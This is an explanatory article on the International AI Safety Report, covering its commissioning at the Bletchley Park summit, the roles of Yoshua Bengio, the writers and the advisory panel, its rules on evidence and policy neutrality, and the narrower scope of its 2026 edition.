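# The International AI Safety Report: origins, mandate and governance

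## What is the International AI Safety Report, and who takes part in it?

The International AI Safety Report (the Report) is a recurring review of the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. It is written mainly for policymakers. The UK government commissioned it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, has chaired every edition, including the most recent, from February 2026. About thirty countries, the European Union (EU), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the United Nations (UN) nominate experts to advise him.

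The 2026 edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), runs to about 150 pages before the references. It opens with a chapter on how the technology works, what it can do now and what it might do by 2030. It then covers the risks one at a time, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of human control over AI systems and effects on jobs, and ends with ways of managing them. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a web page that introduces the previous edition, lists the three questions behind this order: what general-purpose AI can do, what risks come with it, and what techniques exist to reduce them. The report also has an executive summary, and the UK government published the 2025 one in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish.

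### What a scientific assessment is

A scientific assessment reviews existing research for people who have to make decisions. Its writers gather the studies on a question, judge how far each one can be trusted, and set out what the evidence supports, where specialists disagree and what nobody knows yet. The best-known assessments are those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UK government cited as an inspiration when it announced the Report's guiding principles in early 2024.

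This was the plan from the beginning. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement from the second day of the Bletchley summit, promised that the report would summarise the best existing research "rather than producing new material", identify where more research was most needed, and make no policy recommendations.

Three months later, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short document of principles and procedures, set out written rules for the work. The writers must state where experts agree and, where they disagree, explain why and present the debate objectively. They must also acknowledge the limits of the evidence they cite. Because the field moves quickly, they may use high-quality sources that have not gone through peer review, the checking by other scientists that normally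 comes before publication.

That permission matters because some of the evidence on recent AI systems exists only in documents from the companies that make them. When Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2026 that criminals and state-associated groups were using AI tools in cyber operations, they relied on security analyses by AI companies and said so. A review limited to peer-reviewed journals would have had much less evidence on that point. But readers need to notice who produced the underlying evidence.

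The interim report of May 2024, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, records disagreements among experts without settling them. Researchers disagreed about whether AI had made significant progress on causal reasoning (working out what causes what). They also disagreed about how fast AI would advance. Some thought progress could be slow, while others thought it could be rapid or extremely rapid. The report rightly gives no single prediction, since the experts did not agree on one.

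Bengio explains in his foreword that the 2026 Report draws on new research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies expert prediction, to give more specific scenarios and forecasts. Other bodies conducted this research, so the Report still kept to the principle of working from other people's research.

According to Bengio and colleagues, governments have reason to want such a review despite the uncertainty because they face an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments may lock in measures that do not work if they act early, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. An assessment cannot remove the dilemma, though officials can at least learn from it how much is known when they have to decide.

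### General-purpose AI and frontier AI

General-purpose AI means AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts. A model is the trained program, and a system is the product built around it, such as a chatbot. A single system may draft a letter, translate it, write computer code and generate an image. A program that only plays chess is not general-purpose AI.

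Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, so the term refers to different systems from year to year, and the change can be large. Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that AI agents (systems that carry out a series of steps on their own) could reliably complete coding tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before.

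The governments at Bletchley Park asked for a report on frontier AI, but the interim report and the 2025 edition covered general-purpose AI, a wider class. The 2026 edition is still about general-purpose AI, but it concentrates on "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It leaves out topics that the 2025 edition included, such as bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. A topic's absence from the 2026 edition may therefore only reflect the narrower scope.

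### The five parties

The Chair leads the Report, has ultimate responsibility for it, and makes the final decisions on its scope, authors and wording. Only Bengio has held the post. He is a professor at the Université de Montréal and won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science. He is also scientific director of LawZero, a non-profit research organisation, and scientific adviser to Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal.

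The writing team drafts the text. In 2026 it had 33 members: two lead writers (Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl), three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24. Most of them work at universities, research institutes and think tanks.

The senior advisers are prominent researchers who guide the writing team and comment on drafts. There were 24 of them in 2026, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao and the economist Daron Acemoglu. The contributor list for that edition also includes two "advisers to the Chair", Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, who held a separate post that existed only for the planning phase from February to July 2025.

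Governments and international organisations nominate the members of the expert advisory panel, who give the Chair technical feedback on drafts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists nominees from 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU. Some nominees hold government posts and others are academics. In the UK government's July 2025 list (*International AI Safety Report*), Canada's nominee is its Chief Science Advisor, Mona Nemer, and Brazil's is a professor at the University of São Paulo. Panel members do not endorse any policy. The UK government also expects them to promote the findings in their own countries.

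The secretariat organises the work by recruiting writers, convening the panel and collating the panel's comments. In 2026, nine of its staff worked at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and five at Mila.

The UK government drew up the 2024 rules for the interim report and the 2025 edition, and the same five parties reappear in 2026. These are the links between them:

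- The UK government commissioned the Chair and set up the secretariat.
- The Chair appoints the writing team and the senior advisers.
- Governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate the members of the panel.
- The senior advisers advise the writing team.
- The panel advises the Chair.
- The secretariat advises the Chair, including on whom to recruit as writers.

Under these rules, a government that nominates a panel member chooses who comments on the drafts but has no say in who writes them.

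People outside the five parties also comment. Reviewers of the 2026 edition included civil society organisations such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation, and AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The writers considered the comments and used them where they thought appropriate.

Nearly every announcement of the report gives a figure of about 100 experts. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), from the report's Office of the Chair, refers to over 100 international experts, and the UK government described the 2025 edition as "written by 100 AI experts". That description overstates the number of writers, because the total includes the panel, whose members advise on drafts. In 2026, about a third of the hundred wrote the report.

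### What the project has published

The Report has so far comprised an interim report, two full editions and two key updates. A key update is a short report on one part of the evidence, published between annual editions. Bengio and his lead writers introduced key updates because, as they put it in the title of an article, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

| Date | Publication | Summit |
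|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | Interim report | AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 |
| 29 January 2025 | 2025 edition | AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 |
| 15 October 2025 | First key update, on capabilities and what they imply for risks | None of its own |
| 25 November 2025 | Second key update, on technical safeguards and risk management | None of its own |
| 3 February 2026 | 2026 edition | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 |

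Under the 2024 rules, the interim report and the full report that followed were two iterations of one "first report". Bengio and colleagues therefore call the 2026 edition the second report, even though it was the project's third survey of the whole field.

No further edition or key update appears to have come out by early October 2026. The Australian government's page *Second key update* (2025), revised in June 2026, describes the November publication as the second of two. In September 2026, after an event at Daystar University, the Kenyan newspaper The Standard was still covering the 2026 edition as current in *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*.

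The International AI Safety Report is easy to confuse with the preliminary report that the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (hereafter the UN Scientific Panel) released on 1 July 2026 (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). The UN General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts, and Bengio co-chairs it too, with the journalist Maria Ressa. The UN Scientific Panel is separate from the Report and from the Report's own advisory panel. Its findings also cover more subjects, including education, agriculture, human rights and democracy. Bengio gives the UN's work as one reason for the narrower scope of the Report's 2026 edition.

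### Three names for one project

The project has changed its name twice, which can make older documents hard to find. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, it was called the "State of the Science" report, on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI.

By February 2024 it had been renamed the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety. An article from the time, *30 countries to contribute to international scientific report on advanced AI safety*, presents the change as a rebranding that built on the legacy of Bletchley Park and underlined the importance of a continuing global conversation on AI safety. This reads like an announcement and explains little about the change. The wording changed again by May, when the interim report came out as the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI.

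The report took its present name, International AI Safety Report, with the full edition of January 2025. Its mandate did not change. The UK government still described the 2025 edition as fulfilling what the countries had agreed at Bletchley Park, and Bengio remained Chair.

All three names are still in use. The rules have the second name in their title, although the UK government page that links to them, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), now has the third. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) has the new name at the top and the old one in its first sentence. The 2026 edition gives an email address for enquiries containing the words "AI State of Science".

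## Why was it commissioned at Bletchley Park?

In June 2023 British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak agreed with US President Joe Biden that the UK would host an international summit on the risks and regulation of AI, as Silicon UK reported in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The UK published five objectives for the summit that September. The first was a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI, and the second was a process for countries to keep working together on them. By the time the delegates met on 1 November, several well-known people in the AI industry had proposed serving both objectives with a scientific body for AI modelled on the IPCC.

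### The calls for an "IPCC for AI"

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI companies DeepMind and Inflection, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, published the proposal that came closest to the summit's agenda in the Financial Times on 19 October 2023. In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, Suleyman and Schmidt (2023) argued that lawmakers did not understand what AI was, how fast it was developing or where the worst risks lay, and needed to learn this before regulating it. They proposed an International Panel on AI Safety (IPAIS), which would regularly tell governments what AI systems could do and estimate what was coming.

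Suleyman and Schmidt liked that the IPCC only reviews research. They thought an AI panel that did no primary research and made no policy proposals would avoid conflicts of interest and cost little to run. Governments have a large role in the IPCC and approve the summaries of its reports, but Suleyman and Schmidt wanted computer scientists to lead their panel instead of diplomats or political appointees. They also gave it a job specific to AI. Much of the leading research happens inside companies, so IPAIS would be a trusted body for those companies to report to, even before any law required it.

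Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, soon called for something similar. He wanted an international body resembling both the IPCC and CERN, the European physics laboratory, according to the IBTimes UK article *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*.

A fuller plan for IPAIS followed on 27 October. Its seven authors included Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) described a new organisation with experts from around the world and no power to regulate. The organisation would protect companies' intellectual property so that they felt able to share detailed information, and would help to produce measures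 of AI progress where none existed. It would also need a stable source of money to keep its analysis independent. The proposal left the hardest parts for later discussion, including where that money would come from, how to win broad international support and how to keep the organisation out of political controversy.

Suleyman, Amodei and Hassabis all ran companies that built advanced AI, so their companies had an interest in when and how governments regulate it. Suleyman and Schmidt explicitly warned against "over-regulating". This is a reason to read the proposals with some care, though the proposals also called for a body free of commercial bias, and a better-informed government would not obviously be more lenient.

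### From a panel that writes to a panel that advises

Sunak announced his own version on 26 October, a week after the Financial Times article and a day before the fuller plan. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said that the UK would not rush to regulate and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He cited the IPCC as inspiration and promised to propose "a truly global expert panel" at the summit. The countries and organisations attending would nominate its members, and the panel would publish a "State of AI Science" report.

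Sunak's plan resembled Suleyman and Schmidt's, but he did not credit them and may not have taken the idea from them. His plan was also smaller. It included a panel and a report, but did not mention a permanent organisation, its own budget or a channel for confidential information from companies.

The plan changed again the following week, when the UK announced on 2 November that Bengio would chair the report with help from AI academics and that the government nominees would only advise. Yet in his closing remarks that day, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) again described a panel that would publish a report and said that "the whole international community has agreed". Listeners could easily have misunderstood who would write the report.

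The UK kept the IPCC's basic method but dropped most of the institutional structure proposed for IPAIS. The project had no independent funding base, since the UK would supply the secretariat, and no special arrangement for companies to disclose what they knew. The plan covered a single report, due before the next summit, whereas IPAIS would have produced regular assessments. Sunak called it the "inaugural report", which suggests that he expected more, but the UK did not promise a series.

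The smaller plan's clear advantage was that governments could agree to it at once. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that the roughly 150 participants disagreed on other matters, including which risks should come first. Some suggested that voluntary commitments by AI companies would eventually need a legal basis, or that in some circumstances developers should have to prove a model safe before releasing it. The summit left these ideas to later meetings.

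The same summary identifies "fragmented and incomplete understanding" of frontier AI as a key challenge. The UK had published a discussion paper on capabilities and risks on 25 October, but other governments were more likely to accept a review with international advisers than one government's analysis. Because the review would make no recommendations, the United States and China could both support it without agreeing on how to regulate AI. This is probably the best explanation of why the summit produced a report, although the UK government never put it quite that way.

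### What the Bletchley Declaration commits countries to

The Report is based on two texts, which people often treat as one. Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed the first on 1 November, the summit's opening day, and the UK government published it as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

In the Declaration the countries recognise that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether through deliberate misuse or because people fail to control them. They single out cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of concern. They then set themselves an agenda with two parts:

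- They will identify AI safety risks that concern them all, build "a shared scientific and evidence-based understanding of these risks", and keep that understanding up to date as AI improves.
- They will each develop policies that suit the risks, collaborating "as appropriate" and accepting that national approaches may differ.

They also resolve to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, and they look forward to meeting again in 2024.

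The Declaration does not mention a report, a chair, an advisory panel, a deadline or money. The Report is an obvious way to pursue the first part of the agenda, but a country could have honoured the whole Declaration without supporting this or any other publication. The UK government obscured this in May 2024, when it announced the interim report and described the work as "coming as part of the landmark Bletchley Declaration".

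The Declaration is a fairly general political commitment, not a treaty. A treaty creates obligations under international law for the states that join it. In the Declaration, the countries "affirm", "encourage" and "resolve", and the text has no provisions for ratification, monitoring compliance or withdrawal.

### What the chair's statement adds

The second text, the UK government's statement of 2 November, is the first to mention the report. The statement's full title includes the words "Statement by the Chair", where "Chair" means the UK, as chair of the summit, not Bengio.

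The signatories of the Declaration write as "we", whereas in the statement the UK describes what the other countries "have agreed" and lists them as represented at the summit, not as signatories. The statement is therefore weaker evidence than the Declaration of what any government other than the UK had promised, although no source records a country disputing it.

According to the statement, the countries agreed "to support the development of" an international, independent and inclusive report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The UK did not define "support". The statement includes no commitment of money or staff from other countries and does not require them to act on the findings or respond to them.

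The UK had a much more specific role, which was to commission Bengio and set up a secretariat. The panel would consist of representatives from the countries at the summit and from "other partner countries", which could include countries that had not attended. The report would come out before the next summit and inform work at the UN, the OECD and the intergovernmental Global Partnership on AI.

Sunak went a little further in his closing speech the same day, saying that every country had committed to nominate experts and that the UN Secretary-General supported the idea. The UK government also went further in its summary of the summit that day, writing that digital ministers had been "pleased to commit to working together" on the report. Nominating an expert was the only concrete task for other governments, and it would have required very little of them.

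Like the Declaration, the statement is not a treaty. No country signed it, and a government could stop taking part without breaking any legal obligation. Bengio seems to have been realistic about what the summit had achieved. He told Murad Hemmadi of the Canadian news site The Logic that many more governments now understood the risks of AI and had "an informal commitment to do something" (*Bengio backs creation of Canadian AI safety institute*, 2023).

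### Did 30 nations mandate the Report?

Later descriptions of the Report's origin are stronger. Bengio and colleagues write in the abstract of the 2026 edition that the nations attending the summit "mandated" the series, and they make the same claim about the 2025 edition in its abstract. The UK government writes on its page for the 2025 edition that "30 nations agreed" to develop the report and that the result "delivers on that mandate". Both the number and the word "mandate" need checking.

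The number depends on which list one counts:

| List | Countries | Mexico | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November 2023 | 28, plus the EU | No | No |
| Chair's statement, 2 November 2023 | 29, plus the EU | Yes | No |
| Bletchley Declaration, from 23 October 2024 | 29, plus the EU | No | Yes |
| Advisory panel, July 2025 | 30, plus the EU, OECD and UN | Yes | Yes |

Mexico and New Zealand do account for the whole difference between the Declaration's original 28 countries and the panel's 30, though for different reasons.

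New Zealand did not attend the summit, although Silicon UK had named it beforehand among the participating nations. RNZ's *A.I safety commitment signed by 29 countries, NZ not present at summit* (2023) reported on 3 November that the country had not signed the Declaration because nobody represented it there. The government joined the Declaration almost a year later, as Judith Collins, the minister responsible, announced in its *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*.

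Mexico's case is odder because it is missing from Silicon UK's list and from the Declaration, yet the UK listed it on 2 November as a country represented at the summit. Perhaps its delegation attended only the second day, but none of the UK's summit documents explains the discrepancy. If the UK's list is right, Sunak was wrong to say that every nation represented at the summit had signed the Declaration.

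The UK government has been inconsistent about how countries qualified for the panel. In its February 2024 rules, it describes the nominees as coming from each nation "present at" Bletchley Park. In *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, its announcement on the same day, it describes them as coming from nations "invited" to the summit. Only the second description fits New Zealand, which was invited but did not attend.

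Thirty nations agreed to the report at the summit only if the EU counts as a nation. The chair's statement lists 29 countries and the EU, with a note that "countries" includes international organisations. These were not the same 30 countries as those on the panel, one of which was absent from the summit. *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio's 2024 account, refers to a resolution by 30 countries as well as representatives of the EU and the UN, which matches the make-up of the panel at the time but not the list of countries at the summit. *First International AI safety report*, in the trade publication Electronic Specifier, raised the figure to "more than 30 countries", which neither of the November lists supports.

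The word "mandated" is harder to defend than the number. A mandate is normally an instruction, or at least an authorisation, from someone entitled to give it. Neither the Declaration nor the chair's statement contains the word, and neither is a resolution. According to the UK's summary of the summit, the countries "welcomed the UK's initiative", and the government department responsible repeated the phrase to Parliament a week later, in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The order of events also weakens the case for the word, because Sunak announced the idea before the summit, the UK chose the person to lead it, and the other governments then gave their support.

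"Endorsed" would describe what the governments did in November 2023 more accurately than "mandated", though there is a case for the stronger word. The governments publicly agreed that the report should exist, and nearly all of them later nominated someone to advise on it, which goes beyond polite approval. Diplomats also use "mandate" loosely for a political request. The 2026 edition is inconsistent on this. In the executive summary, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that the governments at the summit "initiated" the Report, but in the disclaimer they refer to the governments that "have supported its development", which is close to the 2023 wording.

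### Why the UK did the commissioning

"Commissioned" and "mandated" can both appear in accounts of the same event because they describe different relationships. The summit was a two-day meeting with no permanent staff or budget, so it could not appoint Bengio, employ staff or organise the work. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) could, and it commissioned Bengio. At the time, he told his institute, Mila, that he was honoured "to have been appointed by the UK Government", as Mila's *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK* records.

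Because other countries supported the project, officials in Beijing or Brasília had more reason to rely on the Report than if the British government had ordered it for itself. This probably explains why the UK and the writers have preferred to stress the Report's international origins. That emphasis is fair but incomplete, because the UK took on almost all the practical responsibilities from the start.

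### Why Bengio

The UK government explained its choice of Bengio in *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), calling him "uniquely placed" to lead the work as the most-cited computer scientist in the world, the founder of Mila and an adviser to both the UK government and the UN. His seat on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board may have been especially useful, since the UK wanted the report to feed into the UN's work on AI. The announcements contain nothing about other candidates or how ministers made their choice.

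Bengio also co-chaired the Canadian government's advisory council on AI and had helped to produce a declaration of ethical principles for the field in 2018 (Hemmadi, 2023, *Montreal's Bengio to lead international effort to study frontier AI*). François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's innovation minister, treated the appointment as a sign of his country's leading role in AI governance.

But Bengio had already taken a side in the debate over AI risk. Over the previous year he had repeatedly warned that AI could pose catastrophic or even existential risks. He had signed open letters calling for a pause in the development of more powerful models, more attention to the risk of human extinction and more spending on safety. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and often named with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton as a founder of modern AI, rejected those warnings. Other scholars thought that talk of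 catastrophe distracted people from present harms such as discrimination and job losses. Bengio responded at an event in London the day after the summit that governments should try to deal with both.

In his interview with Hemmadi on 3 November, he said that AI companies should have to show independent scientists that their systems were safe before getting a licence. The report he had just agreed to lead could not recommend this or any other policy.

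It would have been hard to find an AI researcher of Bengio's standing who had said nothing about these disputes in 2023, and a chair with known views is not necessarily biased. But choosing him meant that the report's credibility would depend heavily on who else took part. Bengio told Hemmadi that he expected to bring in specialists in ethics, national security, biosafety, chemical weapons and the social sciences as well as AI.

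Countries with large resource industries had reportedly lobbied to weaken the IPCC's conclusions, and Bengio feared that his report could face similar pressure. He thought the short timetable might help, because there would be less opportunity to interfere with only six months until the first deadline.

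## What is the report asked to do, and what is it barred from doing?

The Bletchley summit gave the report a chair and a deadline but no written brief. The UK government supplied one on 1 February 2024, in its principles and procedures. The first eleven paragraphs set out two objectives and nine principles. They refer to "reports" in general, so the government presumably wanted them to apply to later ones too.

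Most of the principles are about what reports "should" do. Paragraph 11 is firmer: reports "will be neutral on policy issues and will not make policy recommendations". No outside body is responsible for checking whether an edition complies, and there is no complaints procedure, so compliance depends on the Chair and the writers taking the principles seriously.

### Reviewing the literature and keeping up with it

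The first objective is to build a shared, up-to-date and science-based understanding of the safety of advanced AI. The second is to do so by publishing syntheses of the scientific literature on the capabilities and risks of these systems.

The second objective also requires the writers to assess "the scientific basis of current discussions". They can examine the evidence for claims made in public debate, such as the claim that AI is destroying jobs. Bengio and colleagues did this in 2026 and found no effect on overall employment so far, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in a few occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

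A thorough report is hard to keep up to date, because the writers have to stop reading at some point. For the 2025 edition, which the UK government published that January, they stopped on 5 December 2024. OpenAI then released early test results for a new model, o3, which did much better than earlier models on some of the hardest tests of programming and of abstract and scientific reasoning. Bengio wrote in a note at the front that AI had gained capabilities since the team wrote its risk assessments, and that nobody outside OpenAI yet had information on how o3 performed in the real world. This was a sensible way to handle late news, because readers could see which claims had been through the full process.

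The forecasts and scenarios in the 2026 edition raise a different question about what counts as a synthesis. Bengio and colleagues describe them as developed "with" the Forecasting Research Institute and the OECD, which suggests a closer relationship than a reviewer normally has with a published study, though the rules do not forbid this.

Neither objective mentions managing risks, yet the 2026 edition has a chapter of about fifty pages on it. The word "safety" in the first objective is probably broad enough to cover the subject, and officials would have little use for a report that described risks but not how to manage them. But the writers find it hardest to avoid giving policy advice in this chapter.

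### Which sources are good enough

Under paragraph 6 of the UK government's rules, the writers should consider scientific, technical and socio-economic evidence and evaluate it impartially. Under paragraph 9, they may use sources that have not been peer reviewed only if those sources are of high quality, but the rules do not define "high quality".

The writers of the 2025 edition, in the UK government's published text, supplied six signs of a good source:

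- It makes an original contribution that advances the field.
- It engages thoroughly with earlier research and interprets it accurately.
- It discusses possible objections to its claims in good faith.
- It describes its methods and discusses the choice of them critically.
- It is clear about the limitations of those methods.
- It has been influential among scientists.

These are indicators, so a source can presumably fall short on one or two and still qualify. Some flexibility is necessary because a company's account of its own new model may contain little discussion of objections, even when it is the only account available, and a paper published last month is too recent to have become influential.

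Paragraph 10 requires the writers to acknowledge the limits of their evidence. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed evidence gaps in each section and warned in the introduction that the evidence for some risks, particularly those from future AI systems, comes from modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. In the section on making society more resilient to AI-related harm, they reported little concrete evidence that most of the measures work in an AI context.

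### Reporting agreement and disagreement

Paragraph 8 covers consensus and disagreement, and the 2025 edition's treatment of "loss of control" illustrates both. The term refers to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it. The executive summary reports broad consensus that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for this. It also reports that experts disagreed about the next several years. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but considered it serious enough to deserve attention.

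Under the rules, the report should also give the reasons for a disagreement. The 2025 report attributes disagreement about the pace of AI progress to experts' different views on whether "scaling", meaning training models with ever more data and computing power, would overcome the remaining weaknesses.

The summary is less clear about how many experts hold each view. "Some" could mean half the field or a handful of people, and the difference matters to an official deciding how seriously to take a risk. The rules do not require numbers, and reliable ones may not exist, but it is hard to present a debate objectively without giving readers a rough idea of how many experts are on each side.

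### Openness and its limits

Under paragraph 3 of the UK government's rules, the process should be open and publicly known, "subject to any government confidentiality and security classification issues". Each edition therefore names its writers, advisers and reviewing organisations. The exception is understandable, because some panel members are government officials and may know things they cannot disclose, but the rules do not specify who decides what is confidential or whether readers should be told when something is withheld.

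Secrecy limits the report's evidence as well as its process. The 2025 edition acknowledged that a full assessment of biological and chemical risks was difficult because much of the relevant research is classified. A public review may therefore be least complete on the subjects governments have studied most closely.

Paragraph 7 covers transparency about sources and about contributors' interests. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside some reference numbers. It seems to mark material from AI companies, since the references for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 have one and the reference for Apertus, a model from Swiss public universities, does not. The asterisks help readers see how much of a passage depends on what companies have published about themselves.

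The editions probably satisfy the principle on interests least. Their contributor pages give each person's employer or institution, and the 2025 list in the UK government's edition records that Pascale Fung served as a senior adviser before taking a post at Meta. But the pages do not include shareholdings, paid consultancy or research funding, which many scientific journals require authors to declare. A professor who advises an AI company would be listed only as a professor.

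### Describing policy without recommending it

The 2025 International AI Safety Report aims to be highly relevant to AI policy "but not in any way prescriptive", according to the edition published by the UK government. It leaves policymakers to weigh the opportunities against the risks and to decide how cautious to be when a risk is ambiguous.

In a passage on resilience, the 2026 edition describes policy options without recommending any. Bengio and colleagues explain that measures to protect society from AI-related harm benefit many people a little, so no single organisation has enough reason to pay for them. They then write that "the literature discusses a range of ways in which policymakers may influence investment". They list tax credits, public procurement, lighter regulation and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product before it exists. They also list liability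 rules and insurance, which affect who pays when something goes wrong.

The report attributes these options to other researchers, does not rank them and does not say that any government should adopt one. The section ends by leaving open whether incentives should change and how much of the cost governments should bear. An official could still conclude that governments ought to act, since the report describes a shortfall in investment and several ways to fix it. This is consistent with the rule, because researchers can report which measures might achieve an aim without deciding whether the aim is worth the money.

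Bengio and colleagues do not always avoid making recommendations. In the section on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, they write that, to avoid catastrophic harm, developers "should not release models without evaluating risks". The recommendation is mild. It is addressed to developers, not governments, and few people would disagree with it. But it comes under the heading "Challenges for policymakers", and what developers must do before releasing a model was already contested at Bletchley Park.

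Some judgements also imply advice. The International AI Safety Report concludes that current risk management techniques are "improving but insufficient". Techniques can only be insufficient relative to an acceptable level of risk, and policymakers were supposed to choose that level.

Journalists and other readers often miss the distinction. A heading in the executive summary of the 2026 edition says that layering several safeguards makes risk management more robust. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, published by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, a think tank, says the report "recommends" this. The Standard likewise wrote that the report "proposes" finding software vulnerabilities before attackers do. These readings are natural because people who learn that a measure works better usually assume the writers want them to use it.

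Bengio has encouraged this reading at times. When the second key update came out in November 2025, he said it was essential to provide "clear pathways for appropriate and effective risk management", according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. Government ministers, who write some of the forewords, are even freer to take policy positions. In his foreword to the 2026 edition, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called fair access to computing power and data "essential". He was speaking for his government, but the foreword appears in a publication that is meant to be neutral on policy.

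The ban stops the writers from telling governments which laws to pass, but it cannot make the report completely neutral, partly because someone has to decide which risks to include.

### From thirteen risks to eight

Under paragraph 4 of the UK government's rules, reports should aim to be comprehensive about the capabilities and risks of the AI systems in scope. The Chair decides the scope, which for the 2025 edition was general-purpose AI. That edition covered a wide range of risks but excluded autonomous weapons and "narrow" AI, which does one specific task. It also did not try to assess AI's benefits.

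The contents pages show how much changed a year later:

| Type of risk | Sections in the 2025 edition | Sections in the 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content; manipulation of public opinion; cyberattacks; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and crime; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Reliability; bias; loss of control | Reliability; loss of control |
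| Systemic risks | Labour market; global divide in AI research; market concentration; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market; human autonomy |

The report dropped six sections and added one on human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge four of the omissions but not the other two, on the global divide in AI research and on market concentration. Some of that material still appears elsewhere, including a chart showing that 64.5% of notable AI models in 2024 came from the United States and 24.2% from China.

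In his foreword, Bengio gives two reasons for narrowing the report. The first is that emerging risks are highly uncertain, so a rigorous review of the evidence can be especially valuable. The introduction adds that governments find it hardest to decide when to act on the risks scientists understand least. Bengio's second reason is that a narrower report complements other work, including that of the UN Scientific Panel.

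The Carnegie Endowment (2024) had argued for a similar division of labour. It wanted independent scientists to lead an annual assessment that dealt only with the risks of advanced AI and was separate from the UN's broader work. It argued that a dedicated process could be faster and more technical, and that having one organisation produce both reports might make the narrower one slower, less focused and less independent. This is a good argument, though Carnegie has ties to the report. Jane Munga, who works there, was a senior adviser for both full editions, and her colleague Scott Singer was one of the writers in 2026.

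Bengio's reasons do not fully explain which sections were cut. Emerging risks are by definition those at the frontier, but the 2026 report kept scams, fake sexual images and unreliable answers, which do not require the most advanced systems. The 2025 report had listed all three among the harms that were "already well established", together with bias and privacy violations, which the 2026 report dropped. There may have been good reasons for this beyond the definition, such as new evidence on criminal use.

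The change also fits poorly with paragraph 4. The 2025 edition left out certain kinds of AI, as the rules allow. The 2026 edition covers the same kind of AI but leaves out some of its risks, which the rules do not clearly allow. This is perhaps not a breach, since reports need only "aim" to be comprehensive, but a change of this size needed a fuller explanation. Bengio writes that it came "following extensive consultation" but does not say in the foreword whom he consulted or how many of them disagreed.

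### The case for wider coverage

The 2026 change seems to have attracted little published criticism, but it is easy to argue against, partly with material from the report's own editions.

One objection is that the 2026 edition omits risks that are already hurting people. The 2025 edition reported new evidence of subtler forms of discrimination by AI systems, and growing concern about privacy as AI spread into healthcare and workplace monitoring. An official who reads only the 2026 edition could assume that these problems had become less important. Bengio would presumably answer that another review adds more where the evidence is thin than where others already cover the subject. This is a reasonable way to use a limited number of writers, and the 2026 edition does acknowledge the omission, though in a footnote that is easy to miss.

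Another concerns continuity. Bengio and colleagues argue in their conclusion that regular assessment lets people track changes over time. For bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, the record now stops in January 2025. The UN Scientific Panel could continue it, but its preliminary report came out five months after the 2026 edition, and a fuller one isn't due until 2027. The preliminary report fills only part of the gap. It covers environmental impacts, according to The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*, and privacy might come under its human rights theme, but it is less obvious where copyright would go.

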